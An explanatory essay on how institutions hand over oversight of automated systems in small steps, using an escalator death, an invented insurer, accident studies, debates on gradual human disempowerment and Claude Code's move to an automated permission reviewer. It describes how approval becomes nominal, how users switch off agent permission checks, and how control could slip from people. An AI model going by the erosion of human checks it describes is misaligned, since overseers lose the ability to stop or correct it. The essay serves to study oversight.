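# How oversight of automated systems is handed over step by step, and who can interrupt them

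## What it means to oversee and to interrupt an automated system

Human oversight of automated systems means that people watch what the systems do and correct them when they go wrong. These systems range from factory lines and aircraft controls to trading software and programs that decide on benefits or loans. They now include AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with limited human supervision. Institutions seldom give up oversight all at once. More often they hand over review in small steps, a process called incremental delegation. They decide each step separately, so nobody decides how much to hand over in total. Whether people can still step in afterwards depends on both their right to stop a system and their practical ability to stop it before the harm is done. The two are easy to confuse, and an escalator accident in Massachusetts shows the difference.

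### The stop button at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes surveillance video in which riders pass him for more than twenty minutes and nobody presses the marked stop button beside them. Two riders tugged at him briefly and walked away, and nobody called for help for about twenty minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

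Any member of the public may press the red button at the top or bottom of an escalator, a spokesperson for the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) told reporters (Elevator World, 2026). The riders therefore had the authority to interrupt, which is the recognised right, by law, contract or role, to stop or overrule a system. They lacked some part of the capacity to interrupt, which means having the information, time, skill, technical means and willingness to stop a system before the harm is done. The button was within reach, pressing it takes no skill, and there was plenty of time, so they lacked either willingness or knowledge of the button, and the video does not show which. A person who tugs at a trapped man is willing to help in some way but may never think of the button. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they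 approach an escalator, which is sensible if people in an emergency do not look for them.

The MBTA's staff, by contrast, had the authority and the skill, but they took more than 22 minutes to reach McCluskey, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Nobody called them for most of that time, so they probably did not know that anything was wrong. At Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington, a rider with a pushcart fell backwards on a rising escalator, and the station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later, according to *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), a report by the WMSC, which oversees safety on the Washington metro. The difference matters because every emergency has a time budget, which is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and serious harm, and any intervention must be completed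 within it. The budget is a few minutes at most when a shirt is tightening around someone's throat.

On July 31 the same escalator at Davis caught a woman's clothing. WHDH (2026) reported that the person ahead of her hit the emergency stop and that the woman had a hand injury. Perez says the delay was about two minutes, and adds that the MBTA had meanwhile run a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. Riders had the same authority in July as in February, so the change must have been in what they knew or were ready to do. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign caused the change. Riders may have learned the same thing from news coverage of the death, and the person who pressed the button in July was already close to it.

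### Oversight, control and three ways to step in

Oversight means watching what a system does and being able to correct it without doing the task oneself, as a driving instructor does with a learner. Lawmakers and engineers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, try to distinguish them. They start from older work on company boards, in which control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight is monitoring other people's activities without doing things directly. For AI systems, they propose a sharper distinction. Control covers the technical and operational measures that prevent failures before or during operation, such as a fixed limit on what a program may do, or a person judging its actions in real time. Oversight covers review after the fact and policy and governance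 work, such as audits, appeals, accident reports and liability.

Their definition is narrower than ordinary usage, though they relax it themselves. They count an alarm that calls a person when readings look odd as preventive oversight, but it prevents nothing unless that person has a way to intervene. The same holds under the broader definition. For example, a driving instructor with no brake pedal on the passenger side can see a crash coming and shout, but can't brake.

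Where an automated system ends is partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe this as an automated line that someone oversees, or as one larger system that includes a person. The inspector does the same work either way, but the description affects how the company runs the process and whom it asks to explain a bad batch. Some machines, such as fuel injection pumps, work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build in their limits beforehand.

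A person who does step in can do one of three things.

- To interrupt is to make a running system pause or halt. Someone stops a washing machine in mid-cycle because a phone has gone in with the clothes.
- To override is to replace one output or action with a person's decision while the system keeps running. A cashier types in the shelf price when the scanner brings up the wrong one, then carries on scanning.
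- To withdraw is to take a system, or a whole class of systems, out of service until stated conditions are met. A building manager locks a lift until an inspector has passed it.

The right to do one of these does not include the right to do the others. A clerk who may override any letter that a faulty program drafts can correct a hundred of them, but the program will keep drafting more. Only someone with the authority to interrupt or withdraw the program can stop it. A stop can also come from an automated interrupter, which is a device or program that halts or blocks another actor without waiting for a person. For example, a household circuit breaker cuts the power when a faulty kettle draws too much current.

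### Where the person stands

People who supervise a machine can approve each action before it happens, which engineers call "human in the loop". They can also watch while the system acts and step in when they see a reason to, or they can be absent and learn what happened later or never. In practice, these arrangements differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If the supervisor is distracted, a system that needs approval stops, while one that is only being watched keeps acting. The riders at Davis were only watching, and the steps kept moving because no one acted.

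Requiring a person's approval can provide little real oversight, even though it sounds like the strictest arrangement. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person only to meet a formal requirement and were not designed to respond to that person's judgment. Such a person is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

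Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a finer scale, with ten levels of automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and robots could not yet work alone, so engineers had to decide how to divide a job between a distant operator and a computer. The right-hand column of the table matches the ten levels to the three positions.

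| Level | Division of work | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. | does the task |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options. | does the task |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow. | does the task |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out. | does the task |
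| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. | approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person early enough to stop it. | watches |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did. | is absent |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only on request. | is absent |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program calls for a report. | is absent |
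| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and reports only if its program calls for a report. | is absent |

From level 5 to level 6, the effect of a person's silence changes from blocking an action to allowing it. From level 7 upwards, the person cannot prevent an individual action, though someone may still be able to shut down the whole machine.

The scale became very influential, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken it more seriously than expected. Its main weakness is that it assigns a whole system a single level, as if more automation always meant less human control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and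 carrying out the action. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis from North Carolina State University, notes that designers can automate these together or independently. It also raises the question of who decides when the automation switches on, which is related to the question of who may switch it off.

A smoke alarm is highly automated in acquiring and analysing information, because it samples the air and judges whether there is smoke. Deciding what to do and carrying it out are entirely manual, since the people in the house choose whether to fight the fire or leave. Basic cruise control in a car is nearly the opposite. The driver watches the road and picks the speed, and the car works the throttle. The two systems automate different functions, so it isn't useful to ask which is more automated.

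The four functions also show how limited a person's control may be even when that person makes every decision. Suppose a bank's software collects every payment, scores each one for signs of fraud and passes the fifty highest-scoring payments each day to an analyst. The analyst makes every decision to block a payment, but never sees the payments that the software scored too low, and cannot correct those mistakes by judging the fifty more carefully.

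### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a professor of law at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the phrase "kill switch" has misled lawmakers into treating a stop as a piece of equipment. Someone has to be entitled to use the equipment, on grounds that others accept. Perez therefore puts four questions to any arrangement for stopping a machine, and later applies them to some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and to forty AI governance instruments:

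1. What can technically be halted, at which point, how quickly, and with what side effects?
2. Who may halt it, under what conditions, and against whose objection?
3. What evidence is enough to justify a halt?
4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one?

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The whole machine stops at once, anyone present may stop it, the danger is in plain view, and a layperson's judgment is good enough. But when everyone can press the button, it may be impossible to work out afterwards who pressed it without cause.

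A chemical plant is a harder case. Operators have to shut it down in stages. Standards and licences specify in advance which readings require a shutdown, and US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", but the first worker to smell gas may not be one of them. California addressed this gap after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. It requires refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, and gives the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The rule makes use of what the person nearest the danger knows, while leaving the decision to someone trained to carry it out. On a railway, a passenger can raise the alarm, the driver has to act on it, and controllers have to consider the trains behind.

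The question about technical means concerns capacity, and the question about who may halt the system concerns authority. The questions about evidence and knowledge concern both, since someone must have the information and the rules must accept it from that person. None of the four questions covers willingness to act. In the February accident at Davis, every question had a satisfactory answer, yet nobody stopped the system for more than twenty minutes. Perez acknowledges that even the simplest stop depends on a bystander's willingness to act. The definition of capacity should therefore include willingness.

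Authority and capacity can each be present or missing, which gives four combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Has the capacity to interrupt | Lacks the capacity to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the authority** | A sawmill operator sees a colleague's sleeve catch in the rollers and hits the stop bar, as her job allows and her training taught her. | A night manager may shut down the warehouse robots, but the fault warning reaches him by email the next morning. |
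| **Lacks the authority** | A visiting electrician knows which switch would cut the power to a runaway conveyor, but site rules reserve it for the shift engineer. | A customer learns by letter that her bank's software closed her account a week ago. |

The night manager's case is the easiest to overlook. On an organisation chart he looks just like the sawmill operator, because the chart shows his right to stop the robots but not when the warning reaches him. The electrician's case usually gets noticed, because someone will complain afterwards that a person stood by the switch and did not dare to touch it. People can also move from one column to the other without any change in the rules. If the warehouse doubles the speed of its robots, a manager who used to have time to stop them may no longer have it.

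### Safe states and sudden halts

Stopping an automated system helps only if it halts in a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm. For an escalator, this means standing still, but how it stops also matters. Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slowed the steps to rest within 60 inches so that riders kept their balance. An emergency stop is immediate and can throw people down. Perez recounts that the authority at first kept quiet about its stop buttons because it feared that pranks would cause falls. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The officials were right that unnecessary stops can injure people, but they gave too little weight to the risk that nobody would know how to stop an escalator in an emergency.

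Suddenly halting a process plant can cause the disaster its operators want to avoid. A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and the running process keeps these conditions under control. If someone cuts the power or closes a valve at the wrong moment, the reaction may run away or the vessel may release toxic gas. Engineers therefore design the shutdown as a sequence, with several layers of protection. One layer is an automated interrupter, made up of sensors, control logic and valves, that brings the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards that state. This layer can itself be attacked. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was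 discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Taking over from a machine can be as abrupt as stopping it. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology encountered this problem in the late 1970s with a robot arm that could be controlled by a computer or by an operator moving a second, matching arm. When the operator took over mid-task, the two arms were usually in different positions, and the system had to resolve the mismatch before work could continue.

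Perez notes that an AI agent that stops halfway through a job leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. If it has told a bank to make a payment, for example, shutting down the agent does not cancel the payment. A sudden halt can therefore cause problems even though software has no momentum and holds no hot material. A clean stop has to deal with each leftover task and instruction. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but does not define that state.

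## Why oversight is handed over in small steps

A hospital that buys a machine to read blood samples has delegated a task. If its staff continue to check every reading, the hospital still oversees the work. It delegates the review as well when staff stop checking some of the readings, or when a second program checks them instead, and this changes who would notice a mistake.

People can delegate a task without delegating its review, and vice versa. A publisher can let a program translate a novel and pay an editor to compare every line with the original. A writer who uses a spellchecker keeps the task and leaves part of the review to a machine. The difference is harder to see with AI agents because the same person often delegates the task and reviews the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who use an agent want it to finish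 the job and must also judge whether each step is safe. If they approve the agent's requests without reading them, they have delegated the review too, perhaps without meaning to.

### From doing the work to waiting for a call

Review tends to pass to machines in a recognisable order. The table follows an invented travel insurer through it.

| Stage | How the insurer settles a claim | What its staff see |
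|---|---|---|
| A person does the work | A claims handler reads the claim and decides. | Every claim in full |
| The machine suggests | A program proposes a payout, and the handler decides. | Every claim, with a proposal beside it |
| A person approves each output | The program decides, but nothing goes out until a handler approves it. | Every decision, often as a summary |
| A person sees only exceptions | The program settles ordinary claims and passes on any that match the insurer's written rules, such as claims above $2,000. | Claims that match the rules |
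| A person sees only samples | The program settles everything, and a handler rechecks one claim in fifty afterwards. | A random few, after the customer has had an answer |
| The machine decides when to call | The program judges for itself whether a claim needs a person. | Whatever the program passes on |

Institutions skip or combine stages, and some never move past approval. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a single job, so they do not cover the whole handover. For example, an insurer that goes from rechecking one claim in ten to one in fifty has considerably reduced its oversight, even though the program still handles each claim the same way.

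Written exception rules stop a doubtful claim before the answer goes out, but only if someone foresaw that kind of trouble. A random sample can turn up a fault that nobody expected, but too late to help the affected customers. In the last stage, the same fault can cause a mistake and hide it. If the program misreads a serious medical claim as a lost suitcase, it will get the payout wrong and also fail to call anyone.

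### Four kinds of time pressure

Managers who give up a stage of review usually say they had no time for it. This can mean four different things, each with its own remedy.

Some decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them. A bank has a second or two to decide whether a card payment looks fraudulent, and hiring more analysts would not help, because no analyst can read the payment in that time. The bank can let a machine decide or slow the payment down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem will spread, with AI systems working on a scale "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee".

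When a backlog grows, any one case could wait for a person to review it, but there are too many cases for the current staff to review them all. Hiring more staff would solve the problem, so an institution that says "we cannot review all of these" means that it will not pay for more reviewers. Australia's Robodebt scheme replaced staff checks of suspected welfare overpayments with automated calculation, which let the government pursue far more cases than its officials could have worked through by hand.

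Competition and launch deadlines push organizations to hand over oversight even when the work is slow and there is little to review. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to those that give it up, and that states face the same pressure from rival states. The US aviation regulator left more of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing while the company was hurrying to match a competitor's aircraft. A firm that keeps strict oversight when its competitors don't bears the whole disadvantage itself, so the remedy for this pressure is a rule that binds all the competitors at once.

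In an emergency, people have little time and a reason to suspend the normal rules. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that he expects much of frontier AI governance to "be built in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He was referring to a wave of security flaws that AI systems had found in the basic software of the internet. In the published lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball predicts that such urgent matters will overlap, with a new one arriving every month or so. An emergency measure without an expiry date stays in force until somebody has a reason to reopen the question, and few people do once the crisis is over.

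One kind of pressure can lead to another. An insurer that cuts its prices to match a rival sells more policies, receives more claims and ends up with a backlog. How managers describe the problem also matters, because if they call the backlog a matter of speed, people are less likely to suggest hiring more staff.

### Ten reviewers and a growing pile of claims

Suppose the travel insurer has reached the stage where a person approves each output. Its ten reviewers each have six hours a day for reviewing, so together they have 3,600 minutes to divide among the day's claims. The insurer then starts selling cheap policies through an app, and claims double every year while the number of reviewers stays at ten.

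| Year | Claims a day | Time per claim | What a reviewer can do in that time | Reviewers needed to keep 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 12 minutes | Read the file, check the receipts, ring the customer | 10 |
| 2 | 600 | 6 minutes | Read the file and check the largest receipt | 20 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 3 minutes | Skim the file | 40 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 90 seconds | Read the program's summary | 80 |
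| 5 | 4,800 | 45 seconds | Look at the proposed payout and click | 160 |

Each year the managers chose not to hire more reviewers, and the reviewers still got through all the claims. Nobody at the insurer decided that 45 seconds was enough time to review a claim. In all five years the insurer could truthfully tell its customers that a person approved every claim, but by the fifth year the approval was nominal.

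If the reviewers refused to hurry and still spent twelve minutes on each claim in the second year, they would finish 300 claims a day and leave another 300. After twenty working days, 6,000 customers would be waiting, and the reviewers would need another twenty days to clear the backlog even if no new claims came in. Most managers would step in long before that, probably by asking for faster reviews.

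In the fifth year, the ten reviewers would do better to pick 300 claims at random, give each one the full twelve minutes, and let the other 4,500 go out unchecked. If the program gets 2% of claims wrong, it makes 96 mistakes a day, and the sample will contain only about six of them. But reviewers who spend 45 seconds on each claim may not catch any more than that. With the sample, the insurer at least learns how often its program is wrong, and it stops telling customers that someone has looked at their claim.

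An institution can find out whether its reviewers are approving work without really checking it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers take and how often they approve. If review time drops while the approval rate stays constant, reviewers may be paying less attention. Practice or a better screen layout would produce the same figures, so timing alone can't show the cause. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which is a more direct test. They concede that both methods amount to surveillance of the staff, that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people learn to satisfy a measure once they are judged by it.

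### The argument, premise by premise

The insurer's history is one case of a more general argument:

1. Each step is reasonable, given what the people who take it know.
2. They judge it against the step before and not against the starting point.
3. Each step makes it costlier to go back.
4. An institution can therefore reach an arrangement that it would have refused if someone had proposed it at the start.

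Reasonable steps can add up to a bad result when they depend on one another, as they often do in oversight. Suppose one manager at the insurer cuts the random sample from one claim in ten to one in a hundred, expecting the exception rules to catch anything strange. A year later another manager loosens the exception rules, assuming the sample would reveal any trouble. Both had a sensible reason, but each relied on a safeguard that the other weakened. The program may have improved enough in the meantime to make up for this, but someone would have to measure that.

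The choice of comparison matters because small losses compound. Suppose reviewers at first catch 90% of the program's mistakes, and each of five steps reduces that share by a fifth. The share falls to 72%, 58%, 46%, 37% and finally 29%. A board might accept any one of those reductions in exchange for a large saving, but it would probably argue for much longer over a proposal to go from 90% to 29% at once.

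Defenders of the usual practice can argue that last year's arrangement is the right comparison, since the insurer can't go back to 300 claims a day, and that auditors exist to take the longer view. The comparison is reasonable for choosing the next step, but it never shows the total change since the beginning. Auditors can measure that change only if someone recorded what the reviewers caught at the start, which is hard to reconstruct once nobody does the work by hand.

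Going back becomes harder mainly because fewer people are trained to do the work. Anyone can switch off the insurer's program in a minute, but to give each claim twelve minutes again in the fifth year, the insurer must find and train 150 more reviewers. The reviewers it still has may also have lost the skill, since the ability to oversee "depreciates, task by task", in the words of the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. Kulveit and colleagues add that this decline can start before the machine is ready, because firms and workers who expect it to take over a task stop investing in the skill, which makes the takeover more likely.

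Institutions do sometimes reverse course at great expense, usually after a scandal or a lost court case. But because reversing is so expensive, people have to be harmed before an institution has enough reason to do it.

The conclusion is only that an institution can end up with an arrangement it would have refused at the start. People also learn, and an insurer that would have rejected the final arrangement in its first year may be right to accept it in its fifth, after watching the program work. But nobody at this insurer made that judgment. To make it, they would have to look at the whole arrangement as if it were new and ask whether they would set it up today.

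### Drift in refineries, shuttles and fighter squadrons

Researchers who study accidents described this pattern long before AI agents existed. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a general account of it in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen, 1997). He pictured everyday work as movement within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary, often with no equally steady pressure in the other direction.

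People notice financial pressure and workload every day, but they may not see the limit of safe operation until they cross it. Rasmussen thought layers of protection make this worse. When several safeguards back each other up, one can fail with no visible effect, so nobody learns from the failure and the safeguards decay together. The insurer's sample and exception rules are an example.

Rasmussen also held that workers never follow rules to the letter, because the job would not get done if they did. Investigators can therefore find a broken rule after any accident and call it human error, even though workers also broke that rule on all the days without an accident. If a reviewer spends 45 seconds on a claim and the insurer's manual still prescribes a full check, the reviewer will take the blame for a mistake that the staffing made almost certain.

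Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied a case in which people mostly did follow the rules. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber seals in one of its boosters failed in the cold. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan traced how NASA and the company that built the boosters had dealt with the seals since 1981, when engineers first found that hot gas had damaged one. The design did not allow for such damage, but the engineers analysed it and concluded there was a safety margin, and NASA flew again. After that they expected some damage, and when they found worse damage they compared it with what they had already accepted.

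Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the official procedures had approved the risk flight by flight, and rejected the popular account that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Her study is the best evidence for the claim about comparisons, because each decision took the previously accepted level of damage as its standard, and that level rose each time. The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster company advised waiting for warmer weather, and their own managers overruled them.

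On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case but found no culprit. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The book examines what happens when several groups drift separately.

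Commanders write procedures for days when units depend closely on each other. On most days they don't, so each unit adapts the procedures to its own work without harm. When the units do depend on each other, each assumes that the others are still following the written procedures. In northern Iraq, the helicopter crews had got used to staying on a radio frequency that the fighter pilots were not using. The crew of a radar aircraft was responsible for controlling the airspace, but nobody on board stopped the fighter pilots from shooting the helicopters down. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, treats the shootdown as a failure of control at every level of the organisation, which fits Snook's view that no single person's error explains it.

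These works show how drift happens but not how often. Vaughan and Snook each started from a disaster, and Rasmussen was also trying to explain disasters, so their work offers little evidence about organisations that cut corners for decades without harm, or that noticed and corrected themselves. Delegation also differs from drift. The units Snook studied departed from written procedure, while an institution that gives up review often rewrites the procedure as it goes, so its practice still matches its rules. That is closer to what Vaughan found, and it is harder for an auditor to spot because no rule has been broken.

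### From one institution to a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI systems come to do most of the work, this dependence will weaken, and people's deliberate influence will weaken with it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can listen less to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.

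This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each one may do exactly what its owner asks while the overall result moves away from what people want. This is the claim about reasonable steps on a much larger scale. Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the problem may not be enough to stop it, because the remedies undermine each other. If a government taxes AI profits and distributes the money, for example, citizens keep their income but now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The argument is based on incentives and historical comparisons. Kulveit and colleagues have not measured the process, but they propose ways to do so, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend unsupervised.

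Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out the opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), he objects that they describe feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. Societies interpret what is happening to them, and people organise, resist and change direction, so he expects conflict and reversals rather than the steady slide they describe. This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist and why these might fail. The two sides still disagree about how strong the resistance will be, and there are historical examples to support each.

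Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different objection, about speed, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they hold that the pace of this transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. They think existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They do not defend human control for its own sake, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

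If Kapoor and colleagues are right that AI will change institutions slowly, institutions will have more time to notice what they are giving up. It is less certain that they will use that time. Slow change can make each step small enough to pass without discussion, and NASA got used to damaged seals over more than four years. Kulveit and colleagues could also be right, because they are arguing about the direction in which incentives push, while Kapoor and colleagues are mainly arguing about speed.

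Ball offers some evidence for the slower view. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that people who foresaw today's AI five or ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment and "human disempowerment" than there has been. But job figures are a weak test of oversight. The travel insurer employs ten reviewers in both its first and fifth years, so its payroll would not show any change in oversight.

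### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. An Axios report about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prompted the argument. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had argued in February that people would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, although society would need time to adapt. He had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

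Supporters of handing over more decisions point to self-driving cars. They say people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Critics told Mills that such reasoning leads down a slippery slope. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at a conference the same month.

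Amodei responded to the Axios report on the day it appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He described his view as mixed on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", and said that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed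 with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The two sides disagree less than their quarrel suggests, since Altman and Amodei rejected a handover of society in almost the same words. All of these men also sell competing products, and Anthropic had gone public the week before. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task may not hold when the handover is gradual. In a ministry, for example, a program might draft a regulation, then check the draft, and later decide which public objections an official should read. Each of these is a task, but together they could amount to governing, even though no one voted to let the program govern.

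Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, The Straits Times reports. That figure shows how much coding Anthropic has delegated, but not how closely people still review the code. Amodei said that there may need to be limits on using AI too autonomously to build the next AI systems, because their abilities could grow faster than people can control, and that human supervision should stay in place. But in the remarks reported that month, neither he nor his rivals specified how much review their companies would insist on keeping.

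## A measured handover: approving the actions of AI coding agents

Anthropic has published figures on how review passed from people to a machine in Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on the developer's computer until it finishes or needs help. A wrong command can delete a colleague's work, publish a password or damage a system that customers are using. Claude Code used to require the user's approval for every file change and command. Since August 2026, a second AI model has given most of these approvals, unless the user or their employer chooses otherwise.

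### From asking every time to asking rarely

Asking for approval every time was a safe default, but nobody could start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). So in March Anthropic offered some customers an automated reviewer called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change of default in August, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed a week later that it had taken effect. By early December, new versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on other plans too, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

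| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who approves by default |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 24 | Claude Code asks before each file change and command. Users can grant standing permissions. | The user |
| March 24 | Auto mode arrives as an optional preview for Team customers. | The user |
| July 10 | Auto mode opens to all users, still as an option. | The user |
| August 14 | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode. | The automated reviewer |
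| October 22 | Anthropic announces the same default for most other Claude apps on these plans, from the following week. | The automated reviewer |

Many users had begun the handover before Anthropic did. A developer who tires of approving commands can click "don't ask again" or write a rule that approves a type of command automatically. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command at all, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

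Individual users hand over approval step by step in this way. A developer who permits every Python program in order to run one script is probably not thinking about everything else a Python program can do. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, so some users got more checking than they had before. But users who had already set a different default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. The new default therefore mainly switched users who had never changed the setting and were still being asked to approve actions.

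Later versions also made it easier for users to stop being asked for approval. When Claude Code asks to run a command, users can now choose an answer that both approves the command and turns on auto mode for the rest of the session.

### What the approval rates measure

Users accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March. By August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

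Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before starting. In Anthropic's comparison, users reject 39% of these plans and 3% of requests to run a single action. People evidently read some of what the agent shows them. However, a developer may reject a plan simply because another approach would be better, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

The gap does fit how developers divide the work with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. An AI model classified the decisions in them as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it). People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A request to approve a single command therefore concerns execution, which people have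 mostly handed over to the agent.

Habits also change with experience. In February, when asking for approval was still the default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work from an instruction to the agent's next stop.

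Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, now by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but the reasons people gave for interrupting are mostly about getting the work done. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm is not among the common reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The averages don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the same people who interrupt.

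### How the automated reviewer decides

Auto mode deals with each action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the rules that the user or employer has written. A rule can block an action, let it through or require a person's approval.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project without further review, because developers can usually undo such edits.
3. It sends everything else, including most commands and network access, to the reviewer. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second pass reasons at length about the actions that the first one flagged.

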